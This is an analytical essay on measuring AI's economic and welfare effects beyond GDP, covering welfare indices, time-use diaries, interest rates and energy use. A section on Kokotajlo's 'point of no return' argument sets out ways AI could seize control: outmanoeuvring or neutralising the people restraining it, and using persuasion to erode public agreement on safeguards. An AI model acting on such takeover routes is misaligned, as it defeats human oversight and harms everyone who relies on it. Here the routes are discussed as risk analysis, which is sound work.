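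The results for TikTok are not entirely consistent. In the experiment, 60 per cent of its users put a negative value on it, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month's break with classmates may appeal to people who would not want to lose the platform for good. College students may also feel more social pressure than older users. Even so, the experiment shows that consumer surplus can have the wrong sign when one person's use makes others worse off. The experiment found no such result for digital maps, and only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without them.

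Habit is another reason to doubt that using a product proves people benefit from it. The Hamilton Project describes an experiment in which researchers offered people a tool for limiting their time on social media. Using it was optional and earned no reward, yet 89 per cent did so.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for AI leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise. A student might want $200 to give up a chatbot because her classmates use one for their essays, and still prefer a university where nobody used one. Bursztyn's experiment could measure how common such preferences are.

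### Jones and Klenow's index

All the money valuations so far concern particular products, but a technology could also change how long people live or how much they work. In 2016, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow of Stanford published an index that covers both. It combines consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy, according to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*.

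They imagine a person who will live in a country without knowing in advance whether he will be rich or poor there. By what factor, λ, would one have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make living there exactly as attractive to him as living in, say, France? A λ of 0.8 means that moving to France would be like staying in the United States with 20 per cent less to consume. The simple version of the formula is:

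ln λ = (*e*₁ − *e*₀)/*e*₀ × (*ū* + ln *c*₁ + *v*₁ − ½σ₁²) + (ln *c*₁ − ln *c*₀) + (*v*₁ − *v*₀) − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²)

The subscript 0 stands for the United States and 1 for the other country. The terms are:

- *c* is consumption per person, including public services. The logarithm means that doubling consumption adds the same amount of welfare for rich and poor people.
- *e* is life expectancy. The formula multiplies the proportional difference in length of life by the value of a year alive. The constant *ū* sets that value, and Jones and Klenow chose it to match what Americans give up to reduce their risk of death. It comes to about 5 when US consumption equals 1.
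- *v* is the value of leisure. It is roughly −7 times the square of the share of waking time that people spend working, so each extra hour of work costs more than the last.
- σ measures inequality, as the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption. A person who doesn't know where he will end up would accept a lower average in return for a smaller spread.

In 2005, GDP per person in France was 67 per cent of the US figure. The formula gives a different impression of the gap.

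| | United States | France | Effect on ln λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (US = 1) | 1 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Life expectancy | 77 years | 80 years | +0.17 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +0.10 |
| Inequality (σ) | 0.54 | 0.42 | +0.06 |
| Total | | | −0.18 |

A total of −0.18 corresponds to a λ of about 0.83. Three more years of life make up for a third of the French shortfall in consumption, and shorter hours and lower inequality make up for nearly another third. Jones and Klenow's full calculation uses household surveys and also counts inequality in leisure, which raises France to 92 per cent.

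Across countries, the index has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person. The correlation is so high because the richest countries are dozens of times richer than the poorest, and the two measures can still differ greatly for individual countries. Western Europe looks much closer to the United States on the index than its output suggests, while South Africa looks further behind. In figures based on a 1993 survey, South Africa had about 16 per cent of US income but only 7 per cent of US welfare, because lives there were shorter and consumption was extremely unequal.

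The index is an average per person, so it does not reflect population size. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) instead add up welfare over everyone alive. They estimate that, on average across countries since 1960, a 1 per cent increase in population has added about as much to total welfare as a 3 per cent increase in consumption per person. An AI that led people to have far fewer children could therefore raise welfare per person while reducing total welfare.

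### Welfare from interest rates and the price of risk

Jones and Klenow still need a figure for real consumption, which depends on price indices. Trammell and Jones avoid this dependence by asking how much people value staying alive. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. No price index can measure how much better off he would have been with a drug he couldn't buy at any price.

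The value of a statistical life is what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one life. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives the example of workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Together, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for one more expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

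Someone who dies loses all the well-being in the rest of his life. The value of a statistical life is therefore that lifetime well-being, *W*, converted into dollars:

value of a statistical life = *W* ÷ value of an extra dollar

To recover *W*, one has to know how much well-being an extra dollar brings. Nobody can observe that, but interest rates show how it changes. If people can earn 5 per cent by saving and don't want to save more than they do, a dollar next year must be worth less to them than a dollar now. Part of the difference is impatience, and the rest is a fall in what a dollar adds to their lives. Combining the two steps gives:

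growth in *W* = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put growth in the value of a statistical life at 6.0 per cent a year, impatience at 1 per cent and the interest rate at 4.7 per cent. These figures imply that lifetime well-being grew by 2.3 per cent a year and was almost seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Conventional calculations from real consumption show that it roughly doubled.

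The formula needs no list of goods, because any invention that makes life more worth living, whether antibiotics, string quartets or a chatbot, raises the amount people will pay to stay alive. It also covers freedom, clean air and anything else that affects how much people value their lives. It needs no correction for inflation, because a general rise in prices raises both the value of a statistical life and the interest rate. The measure therefore avoids the path dependence that Trammell finds in real GDP.

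The measure's weakness is its data. Trammell and Jones use a baseline interest rate 1 percentage point above the rate on short-term government debt. They acknowledge that if the right rate were 4 points above it, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. The results for shorter periods are also hard to believe. Measured well-being grew by 10.1 per cent a year in the 1940s and shrank by 0.5 per cent a year between 1980 and 2024. Taken literally, the second figure means that Americans' well-being fell by about a fifth over the years that brought the personal computer, the web and the smartphone. An interest rate one point lower would turn that decline into growth.

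One problem is that the series combines different kinds of estimate. The figures for 1940 to 1980 come from the wages of young men, while the latest is a value that the US Department of Transportation uses for everyone. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* also lists reasons why people might pay more for safety even if life had not improved. They may have stopped believing in heaven, or they may now worry more about risks they used to underestimate.

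Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI that GDP misses may appear in the value of a statistical life. That may be true over several decades, but an error of one percentage point in either input changes the result by one percentage point a year, so this measure is not yet precise enough to distinguish ordinary progress from growth of 4 or 5 per cent.

### What each measure repairs

Each of the three measures corrects some of GDP's failings and leaves others in place.

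| Failing of GDP | GDP-B | Jones and Klenow | Trammell and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out free goods and much of the value of new ones | Repairs it, if survey answers are accurate | Inherits it | Repairs it |
| Leaves out longer lives and more leisure | Mostly inherits it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Ignores inequality | Inherits it | Repairs it | Inherits it |
| Doesn't deduct the harm from products people wish did not exist | Can count them as a gain | Inherits it | Repairs it in principle |
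| Depends on the order in which goods arrive | Inherits it | Inherits it | Avoids it |

GDP-B would probably be the easiest to add to official statistics, since a statistical office could repeat the same survey every year. As Trammell notes, Jones and Klenow's index is path-dependent, like real GDP, because it starts from real consumption. But it responds quickly to changes in health, since statisticians calculate life expectancy from the current year's death rates.

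### Longer lives with ordinary growth

Suppose AI has little effect on most work but speeds up medicine, and over ten years it adds 20 years of healthy life to an American life expectancy of 80. Consumption and output per person keep growing at 2 per cent a year, and leisure and inequality don't change. If the value of a year alive in Jones and Klenow's formula is about 5, then:

ln λ = (20/80 × 5) + (10 × ln 1.02) = 1.25 + 0.20 = 1.45

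Welfare is then 4.3 times as high after ten years, as if consumption had grown by 15.6 per cent a year.

| Extra years of life after ten years | Growth in output per person | Equivalent growth in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| 5 | 2% a year | 5.2% a year |
| 10 | 2% a year | 8.6% a year |
| 20 | 2% a year | 15.6% a year |

With 20 extra years of life, this AI would easily pass a 10 per cent threshold for welfare but fail even a 5 per cent threshold for output. Output might be lower than the table assumes, because cheap cures would reduce spending on hospitals and, if people still retired at 65, a smaller share of the population would be working.

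The result depends heavily on the value of a year alive. If that value were 2.5 instead of 5, welfare would grow by 8.6 per cent a year and miss the 10 per cent threshold. The formula also has no term for illness, so 20 years in a hospital bed would count as much as 20 healthy ones. A threshold meant to reward healthy life would need a measure of health as well as lifespan.

A society with powerful AI might even choose slow growth in output. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, shows that as people grow richer, the value they put on life may rise faster than their consumption. They may then prefer safety and medicine to faster growth, and the best rate of growth in consumption could be well below what technology allows.

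A threshold that is a multiple of past growth would be harder to pass, because past welfare growth already includes gains from longer lives. In Jones and Klenow's data, average welfare grew by about 3.1 per cent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1 per cent for income. Ten times the welfare rate is 31 per cent a year. To sustain that for a decade with ordinary growth in consumption, AI would have to add about 40 years to life expectancy.

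## Time use as a measure of changed lives

A technology can change how people spend their days even if it doesn't lengthen their lives. If a chatbot helps a father finish his paperwork half an hour sooner and he spends that time reading to his daughter, no price reflects the change, but a record of how he spent his day would show it.

### What a time diary records

The American Time Use Survey asks each person to go through the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Researchers sort the activities into categories and multiply the daily averages by seven to get weekly hours. Aguiar and Hurst (2006) point out in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that the day has to add up to 24 hours, so people can't exaggerate one activity without cutting another. When surveys simply ask for weekly working hours, people tend to give round numbers that are too high.

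Diaries probably miss a lot of holiday time. In the American surveys, interviewers assigned each household a day of the week, and if nobody answered they tried again a week later. They rarely reached families who were away.

### More leisure than in 1965, but not than in 1900

Aguiar and Hurst linked five American diary surveys conducted between 1965 and 2003, covering people aged 21 to 65 who had not retired. Men's paid work, including commuting and breaks, fell by 11.6 hours a week, while their unpaid work at home rose by 3.7. Women did more paid work, but their unpaid work fell by 11.1 hours. Total work fell by nearly eight hours a week for both men and women.

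How much of this counts as leisure depends on the definition, and Aguiar and Hurst used four. They adjusted all the figures for changes in age, education and family.

| What counts as leisure | Men, change in hours a week | Women, change in hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socialising, hobbies and play with children | +6.4 | +3.8 |
| The above, plus sleep, meals and personal care | +6.4 | +4.9 |
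| The above, plus other child care | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| Everything except paid work and housework | +7.9 | +7.7 |

The third row is less reliable than the second, because the 2003 survey covered child care more thoroughly than the earlier ones. Even the narrowest definition gives several extra weeks of free time a year. Aguiar and Hurst value the gain in leisure at 8 to 9 per cent of consumer spending, so it would matter in a welfare index such as Jones and Klenow's.

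*Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010) combines nearly every American time-use study since 1912 with census and employment data. It finds that Americans aged 25 to 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900, although output per hour had risen eightfold. Ramey counts looking after children as work, which explains part of the difference from Aguiar and Hurst's broader measures.

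Her housework figures are hard to reconcile with the view that washing machines and vacuum cleaners freed women's time. Most families acquired their appliances before 1965, yet full-time housewives did only a few hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and women of prime working age did six hours less. Prime-age women's weekly housework then fell by another 12 hours by 2005, with most of the drop coming by 1975. Men took on much of the housework that women stopped doing. Averaged over people of all ages, housework rose slightly during the century, partly because households got smaller and each one still needed somebody to cook and clean.

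One possible explanation is that families used the machines to get more done. If a machine halves the time a load of washing takes and the family washes its clothes twice as often, its time diary will show the same amount of time spent on laundry. The family benefits from cleaner clothes but gains no free time.

### Pricing the internet by the hour

Once a household has paid for its internet connection, another hour online usually costs no money. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) argues that the relevant cost is then the value of the person's time. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used this idea in 2006 to estimate what the internet was worth to Americans.

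They started from the fact that a person who spends an hour online could have spent it earning money. Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour after tax and spends ten hours of her free time online each week. She could have earned $200 in those hours, far more than her share of the broadband bill. Since she chooses to spend them online, they must be worth at least that much to her.

The surplus above $200 depends on how readily she would do something else if time online became more expensive. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated this by comparing people on different wages. A surgeon gives up more in wages for an hour online than a shop assistant does. The surgeon should therefore spend noticeably less of her free time online if other pastimes are good substitutes, but only slightly less if they are poor ones.

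The result is an elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when its full cost rises by 1 per cent. If demand falls along a straight line as the cost rises, the surplus is the full cost divided by twice the elasticity. If the elasticity instead stays the same at every cost, the surplus is the full cost divided by the elasticity minus one. For the woman in the example:

| Elasticity | Weekly surplus, straight line | Weekly surplus, constant elasticity |
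|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $83 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | $67 | $400 |
| 3 | $33 | $100 |

All six answers are consistent with the same ten hours. They differ so much because they depend on what she would do if an hour online cost several times her wage, which nobody has observed. A time diary can therefore show that the internet matters to people, but its dollar value comes largely from an assumption about how readily they would substitute other things for it.

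Goolsbee and Klenow's upper estimate of the internet's value to users was 3 per cent of "full income", which is a person's income plus the value of their leisure. For the median person in their data, this was about $3,000 a year. In 2005 the internet's share of people's time was 30 times its share of their spending, so a method based on spending alone would have missed most of the value.

Syverson used this method for the largest estimate in his test of the mismeasurement hypothesis, $842 billion. For 2015 he added $42,100 of income per person to $86,300 for leisure, which he valued at the average after-tax wage for 10.8 hours a day. He took 3 per cent of the total, about $3,850, as the internet's value to each user. That is generous, since the 10.8 hours include housework. But he also applied 3 per cent to 2004, so his estimate grows only because broadband spread from 12 to 80 per cent of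 people. It leaves out anything that made the internet better in those years, such as the smartphone. If the internet had become twice as valuable to each user by 2015, the gain would be about $1.8 trillion, or two-thirds of the output he was trying to explain instead of less than a third. This test is therefore weaker than it looks, though his other tests don't depend on the same choice.

The method also assumes that people are glad they spent their time the way they chose to. The students who would have paid to get everyone off TikTok also used it themselves, and Goolsbee and Klenow's formula would count that time as a benefit.

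### Better games and fewer hours worked

Better leisure can also reduce measured output. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) examines American men aged 21 to 30, excluding most full-time students. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, their paid work fell by 1.8 hours a week and their leisure rose by 2.3 hours. Their time on video games and other recreational computing rose by 2.7 hours a week, or 60 per cent.

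The men may have played more because they had lost work, or worked less because the games had improved. To separate the two, Aguiar and colleagues looked at how people used extra free time when jobs disappeared in some states and industries but not in others. When young men's leisure rose by 1 per cent, their gaming and computer time rose by about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, the extra leisure these men had by 2014–17 would have raised their computer time by 22 per cent. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 percentage points of the increase to better technology.

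"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" calculates that better games and computers made young men's free time more valuable and so reduced their working hours by about 2 per cent, nearly half of the fall recorded in time-use diaries. It finds no such effect for older men, and it attributes most of the sharp drop in young men's work during the recession of 2007–09 to a shortage of jobs.

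The exact split depends on their model, but extra free time can't fully explain the rise in gaming, because young men spent less time on all other leisure combined even though they had more leisure in total. It is less clear whether the games got better or just became harder to put down. Aguiar and colleagues would count either change as an improvement in technology, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether gaming is habit-forming.

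If men in their twenties do a tenth of all paid work, a 2 per cent fall in their hours lowers national output by about 0.2 per cent. That effect is small, but an AI that produced irresistible entertainment could also have the unexpected effect of reducing GDP, because people would work less. The reduction would be larger if the AI appealed to people of all ages.

### Chatbots at home and hours saved at work

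People use chatbots mostly outside work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify a sample of messages to ChatGPT by purpose.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day unrelated to work | 238 million | 1,911 million |
| Messages a day for work | 213 million | 716 million |
| Share unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |

The share rose mainly because existing users changed what they asked for, not because new users were different. The sample leaves out the plans that OpenAI sells to businesses, so the true share of work messages was higher than the sample shows. Chatterji and colleagues think AI affects life outside work about as much as it affects paid work, and possibly more. Message counts are weak evidence for that, because a message may save its sender an hour, save no time or take up an evening.

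Economists have directly estimated how much time generative AI saves in paid work. In a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, they ask workers who used it in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, users in November 2024 saved an average of 5.4 per cent of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. A fifth of them reported saving at least four hours, and a third reported an hour or less.

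*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates that AI saved 1.6 per cent of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent a year later, counting workers who don't use it. In a 40-hour week, 2.2 per cent is about 53 minutes. If workers took all of it as free time, their gain would be about an eighth of the increase in leisure that Aguiar and Hurst found for 1965–2003 when they counted child care as leisure.

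These answers are guesses about how long a job would have taken, so they are less reliable than a diary of what people did. They also don't show how workers used the 52 minutes. Workers don't seem to have taken them as a shorter week, because total hours in American business rose slightly in 2025 while the number of jobs hardly grew. Some probably did more work, which would appear in the productivity statistics, and others may have spent the time chatting or shopping online at their desks. A diary would be little help with the second group, since it usually records all time at work as work.

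### The same hour can be better or worse

A diary records what people did, but not how good it was. An hour of television counts the same in 1965 as it does today, although today's viewer can choose from thousands of programmes. The quality of work can also change without showing up in a diary. Ramey suggests that people may have used some of their growing wealth to make jobs more pleasant, which would have given them less reason to want shorter hours.

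Free time is not always welcome. Aguiar and Hurst found that leisure rose by 7.9 hours a week for men as a whole but by only 3.8 for men with jobs. About half of the increase therefore came from more men being out of work and having much more free time. Time diaries could show the same rise in average leisure whether men moved to a four-day week or gave up looking for jobs.

People also do several things at once. Time-use figures usually count someone who cooks while listening to a podcast as only cooking, so they record no time for the podcast. AI agents add to what the figures miss. If an agent plans a family's holiday while the parents spend the afternoon at the park, the diary records the afternoon at the park but not the planning they avoided.

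### A threshold in hours

A time-use threshold could count the hours that people move from one broad use of time to another. It can't be a growth rate, because the length of a day is fixed. Researchers would add up the sizes of the changes in paid work, housework, child care, education and leisure, then halve the total so that each hour counts once. AI might then count as transformative if the average adult in a named country moved at least ten hours a week within ten years. Ten hours is about 30 per cent of the average weekly paid work of Americans aged 31 to 55.

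The table applies this to past changes in the United States. The figures for periods that began before 2004 are minimums, because they come from the largest single change in each group's week.

| Group | Period | Hours moved a week | Average per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of prime working age | 1900–2005 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Women of prime working age | 1900–2005 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Men aged 21–65, not retired | 1965–2003 | 12 | 3.1 |
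| Women aged 21–65, not retired | 1965–2003 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Men aged 21–30 | 2004–07 to 2014–17 | 3 | 3 |
| Women aged 21–30 | 2004–07 to 2014–17 | 3 | 3 |
| Men aged 31–55 | 2004–07 to 2014–17 | 1 | 1 |
| Women aged 31–55 | 2004–07 to 2014–17 | 2 | 2 |

Computers clearly fail the time-use test. In the decade when smartphones spread, no broad category of activity changed by more than about three hours a week. Narrower categories would show more change, since much of the effect of computers was to replace one kind of leisure with another. Computers also can't account for much of the earlier rise in leisure, because roughly half of it came before 1975, when hardly anyone had a computer at home.

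The decline in working hours since 1900 also falls short of the threshold, and by more than the well-known drop in factory hours suggests. The standard factory week fell from about 60 hours to 40, but factories employed only a fifth of workers in 1900. Averaged over all men of prime working age, paid work fell from 50 hours a week to 41 by 1940 and 37 by 2005. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a week of about 15 hours within a century. Even a fall from 50 hours to 15 over that time would have been 3.5 hours a decade, still far below the threshold.

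Prime-age women came closest in 1965–1975, when their housework alone fell by more than six hours a week. Most of them already had their appliances, so a new machine is not the obvious cause. A threshold of this kind would therefore need separate evidence that AI caused the change. The change would also have to last for several years, because a recession can shift hours quickly. For example, young men's paid work fell by nearly four hours a week between 2007–08 and 2009–10.

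The count should include unemployment, because AI that put a third of adults out of work would have transformed their lives. Publishing separate figures for people with and without jobs would show which kind of change had occurred.

Passing a test based on time use would be strong evidence of a transformation, but failing it would be weak evidence against one. Americans became eight times as productive over the twentieth century, and those of prime working age took almost none of the gain as free time. If people respond to AI in the same way, they could become many times richer and still spend their weeks much as they do now.

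## Changes that may come before economic growth or without it

Output, productivity, welfare indices and time diaries all record effects that have already happened. People who worry about losing control of AI want an earlier warning. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth figures may well not provide one, because AI could determine who controls the future while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate.

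### Losing control at ordinary growth rates

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks forecasters should try to date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but each would require particular abilities and follow them after some delay. The two will come at about the same time only if the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar, and he sees no reason to assume either.

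He describes several ways in which people could lose control first:

- Political or military skill may be easier to build than the skills needed to automate an economy, and one system may be enough. A political faction could afford an AI strategist that costs a million dollars a day, whereas AI has to be cheaper than people to replace them in most jobs.
- Taking power may be quicker than raising growth, which requires new products, robots and factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
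- An AI might only have to neutralise the few people trying to restrain it, for example by backing officials who already believe that its safety training worked.
- A company or government that dismisses the risks could use weaker AI to win the argument, or AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI off the market.
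- Destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo counts dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could accelerate world growth.
- AI might speed up research so much that a dangerous successor arrives before companies have put the useful version to work.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Many people outside Europe had lost much of their influence over the future long before growth statistics would have shown it. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

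Kokotajlo has a similar objection to Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow if economic output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It can outmanoeuvre anyone who might restrain it, but it is too expensive to replace many workers. The takeoff could still count as slow, even though people lost control soon after the AI was built. Kokotajlo would judge speed by conditions just before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have already served as warnings and whether many developers have comparable systems. He admits that these conditions lack precise criteria.

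### The replies to Kokotajlo

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett adds evidence for its argument. He writes that technological revolutions generally precede the productivity growth they cause, and that growth may even slow while people pay the costs of adopting the technology. Steam and electricity fit this pattern. The pattern supports only half of the argument, because a long wait for growth leaves more time for people to lose control but doesn't show that they will.

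According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could deploy each version widely in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Christiano also objected to the historical example. Growth had already sped up in some places by 1700. Britain's population more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, while the previous doubling had taken about five centuries. Someone watching the leading countries would have had an earlier warning than someone watching the world total.

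Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth will accelerate only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent. By then, AI might also be able to do the few tasks needed to take control.

His claim is weaker than it first appears, because in another reply he defines acceleration as growth of about 9 per cent a year or more. If world growth rose from 3 to 6 per cent and people then lost control, he would be right about the order of events, but there would still have been a warning in the statistics.

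Kokotajlo shows that people could lose control before or after growth accelerates, which is enough to make output an unreliable guide. His stronger claim, that they will probably lose control first, also requires that a few AI systems be enough to take power, that they do so faster than profitable uses of AI spread, and that nobody be able to reverse it afterwards. The slow economic response to AI so far is evidence about how fast its uses spread, but not evidence that a few systems could take power.

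### Mathematical ability and measured output

AI capabilities can advance far ahead of economic output. In the autumn of 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, just after a year of ordinary growth in the US economy.

Slow adoption explains part of the gap, but instant adoption would not have closed it, because very few people prove theorems for a living. Suppose research in pure mathematics accounts for a ten-thousandth of an economy's costs. Under the task formula Acemoglu used, making all of it free would raise TFP by only 0.01 per cent. Mathematicians had also spent decades deriving results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so one immediate effect of the proof was to make those results certain.

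A test of ability can also give a false warning. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, but when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, anyone who regarded chess as the height of human thought might have expected machines to take over office work soon afterwards. The Riemann proof is better evidence of general ability, since people also use Claude to write software. It would be even better evidence if Claude had worked without a mathematician.

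*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short online post, gives another reason why capable AI may not lead to economic growth. If governments stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, as some people expect, very capable tools could exist without making everyone rich. A commenter on the post asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists.

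### Wages and jobs

Employment in a single occupation, such as typing, can reveal changes that don't show up in national output, as it did for Britain's handloom weavers. But an occupation can vanish without the rest of the economy changing much, so a test of transformation needs a broader measure.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. In US private business it was about 62 per cent in 2025, going by the weights in BLS's productivity figures. It can fall even when the economy hardly grows. If a company replaces a clerk paid $50,000 a year with AI that costs $49,000, it saves only $1,000, but the $50,000 that used to be wages now goes mostly to the owners of the AI and the computers it runs on. If companies replaced workers earning a quarter of all pay in this way, and those workers found no other jobs, the labour share would fall to about 47 per cent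 while output barely rose.

A similar but smaller change seems to have happened in Britain before growth accelerated, during Engels' pause, when wages lagged behind output. If the figures for earnings and output used the same prices, workers' share of income fell by nearly a tenth between 1770 and 1830, and they had regained less than half of it by 1860.

The labour share can also fall without transformative AI, however. The fall in US employees' share of income after 2004 came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The share could also stay high during a transformation. If a few essential tasks still needed people and limited output in the rest of the economy, pay for those tasks might rise enough to offset the wages lost elsewhere.

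Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would show whether people were leaving work altogether. The measure would lag, because someone who loses her job to AI still counts for as long as she keeps looking for another. It also changes for reasons other than technology, as when the US rate fell from about 67 per cent in 2000 to about 63 per cent in 2019, largely because the population aged. Looking only at people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of ageing.

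### Interest rates

Bond prices could move years before jobs do, because investors who lend for 10 or 30 years must consider what the world will be like when they are repaid. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save either. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest model:

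*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is growth in consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, includes any yearly risk of extinction. The term σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year, and economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. The table shows *r* if ρ is 1 per cent.

| Expected growth per person | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
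| 2% a year | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% a year | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% a year | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% a year | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.95 per cent in December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). That fits expected growth of about 2 per cent if σ is 1, or about 4 per cent if σ is 2, but it doesn't fit growth of 30 per cent in any column. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in an earlier post, when rates were even lower, that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

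The test is good at ruling out that investors confidently expect explosive growth, but poor at detecting milder expectations. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that even growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect from interest rates. A modest chance of explosive growth would also be hard to detect. If investors saw a 20 per cent chance that growth would jump from 2 to 30 per cent for the last two years of the decade, the ten-year rate, with σ at 1, would be about 3.9 per cent instead of 3. The actual rate has risen by more than this 0.9-point difference since the end of 2022, when it was 1.6 per cent.

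Chow and colleagues found evidence that real interest rates follow expected growth by comparing them with professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a jump in expected growth from 3 to 30 per cent would add about 14 points to real rates, though no country in the data has come close to such a change. Expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

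*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year US rates between February and September 2026 was in real rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the increase across major economies to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

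This borrowing shows that the companies expect AI to be profitable. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But the borrowing raises interest rates whether or not the companies are right. In November, inflation-protected bonds fell in value, so their yields rose, even as investors worried more about an economic slowdown. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a sell-off in AI shares and central banks' greater willingness to tighten policy. The higher yields were therefore not a sign that investors expected faster growth.

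Some economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that if AI makes future goods much better, a dollar spent later may bring more satisfaction than a dollar spent now, so people would save more. Trammell's new goods could have the same effect, as Chow and colleagues concede. Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which most of the gains from automation go to only some households. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. If people's wealth determines how much AI labour they will control,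 competition for wealth pushes rates up before any breakthrough.

The most direct evidence supports the doubters. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

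In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for progress in AI to make investors expect either change. AI might instead enrich people who save a lot, for example, or make government debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously but make it hard to know which direction of movement to watch for.

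Kokotajlo suggests that the market value of leading AI companies is a better guide than world output. Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange. News of faster growth could also raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits and could make share prices fall.

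### Energy use

Energy use measures the physical scale of a technology without relying on prices. It would have given an early sign of steam's importance. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per British worker grew about thirteen times as fast as output per hour.

Electricity use for AI would rise as companies switched on new data centres, probably before the rest of the economy had reorganised around them. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If their consumption doubled every two years, by 2036 they would need about as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024.

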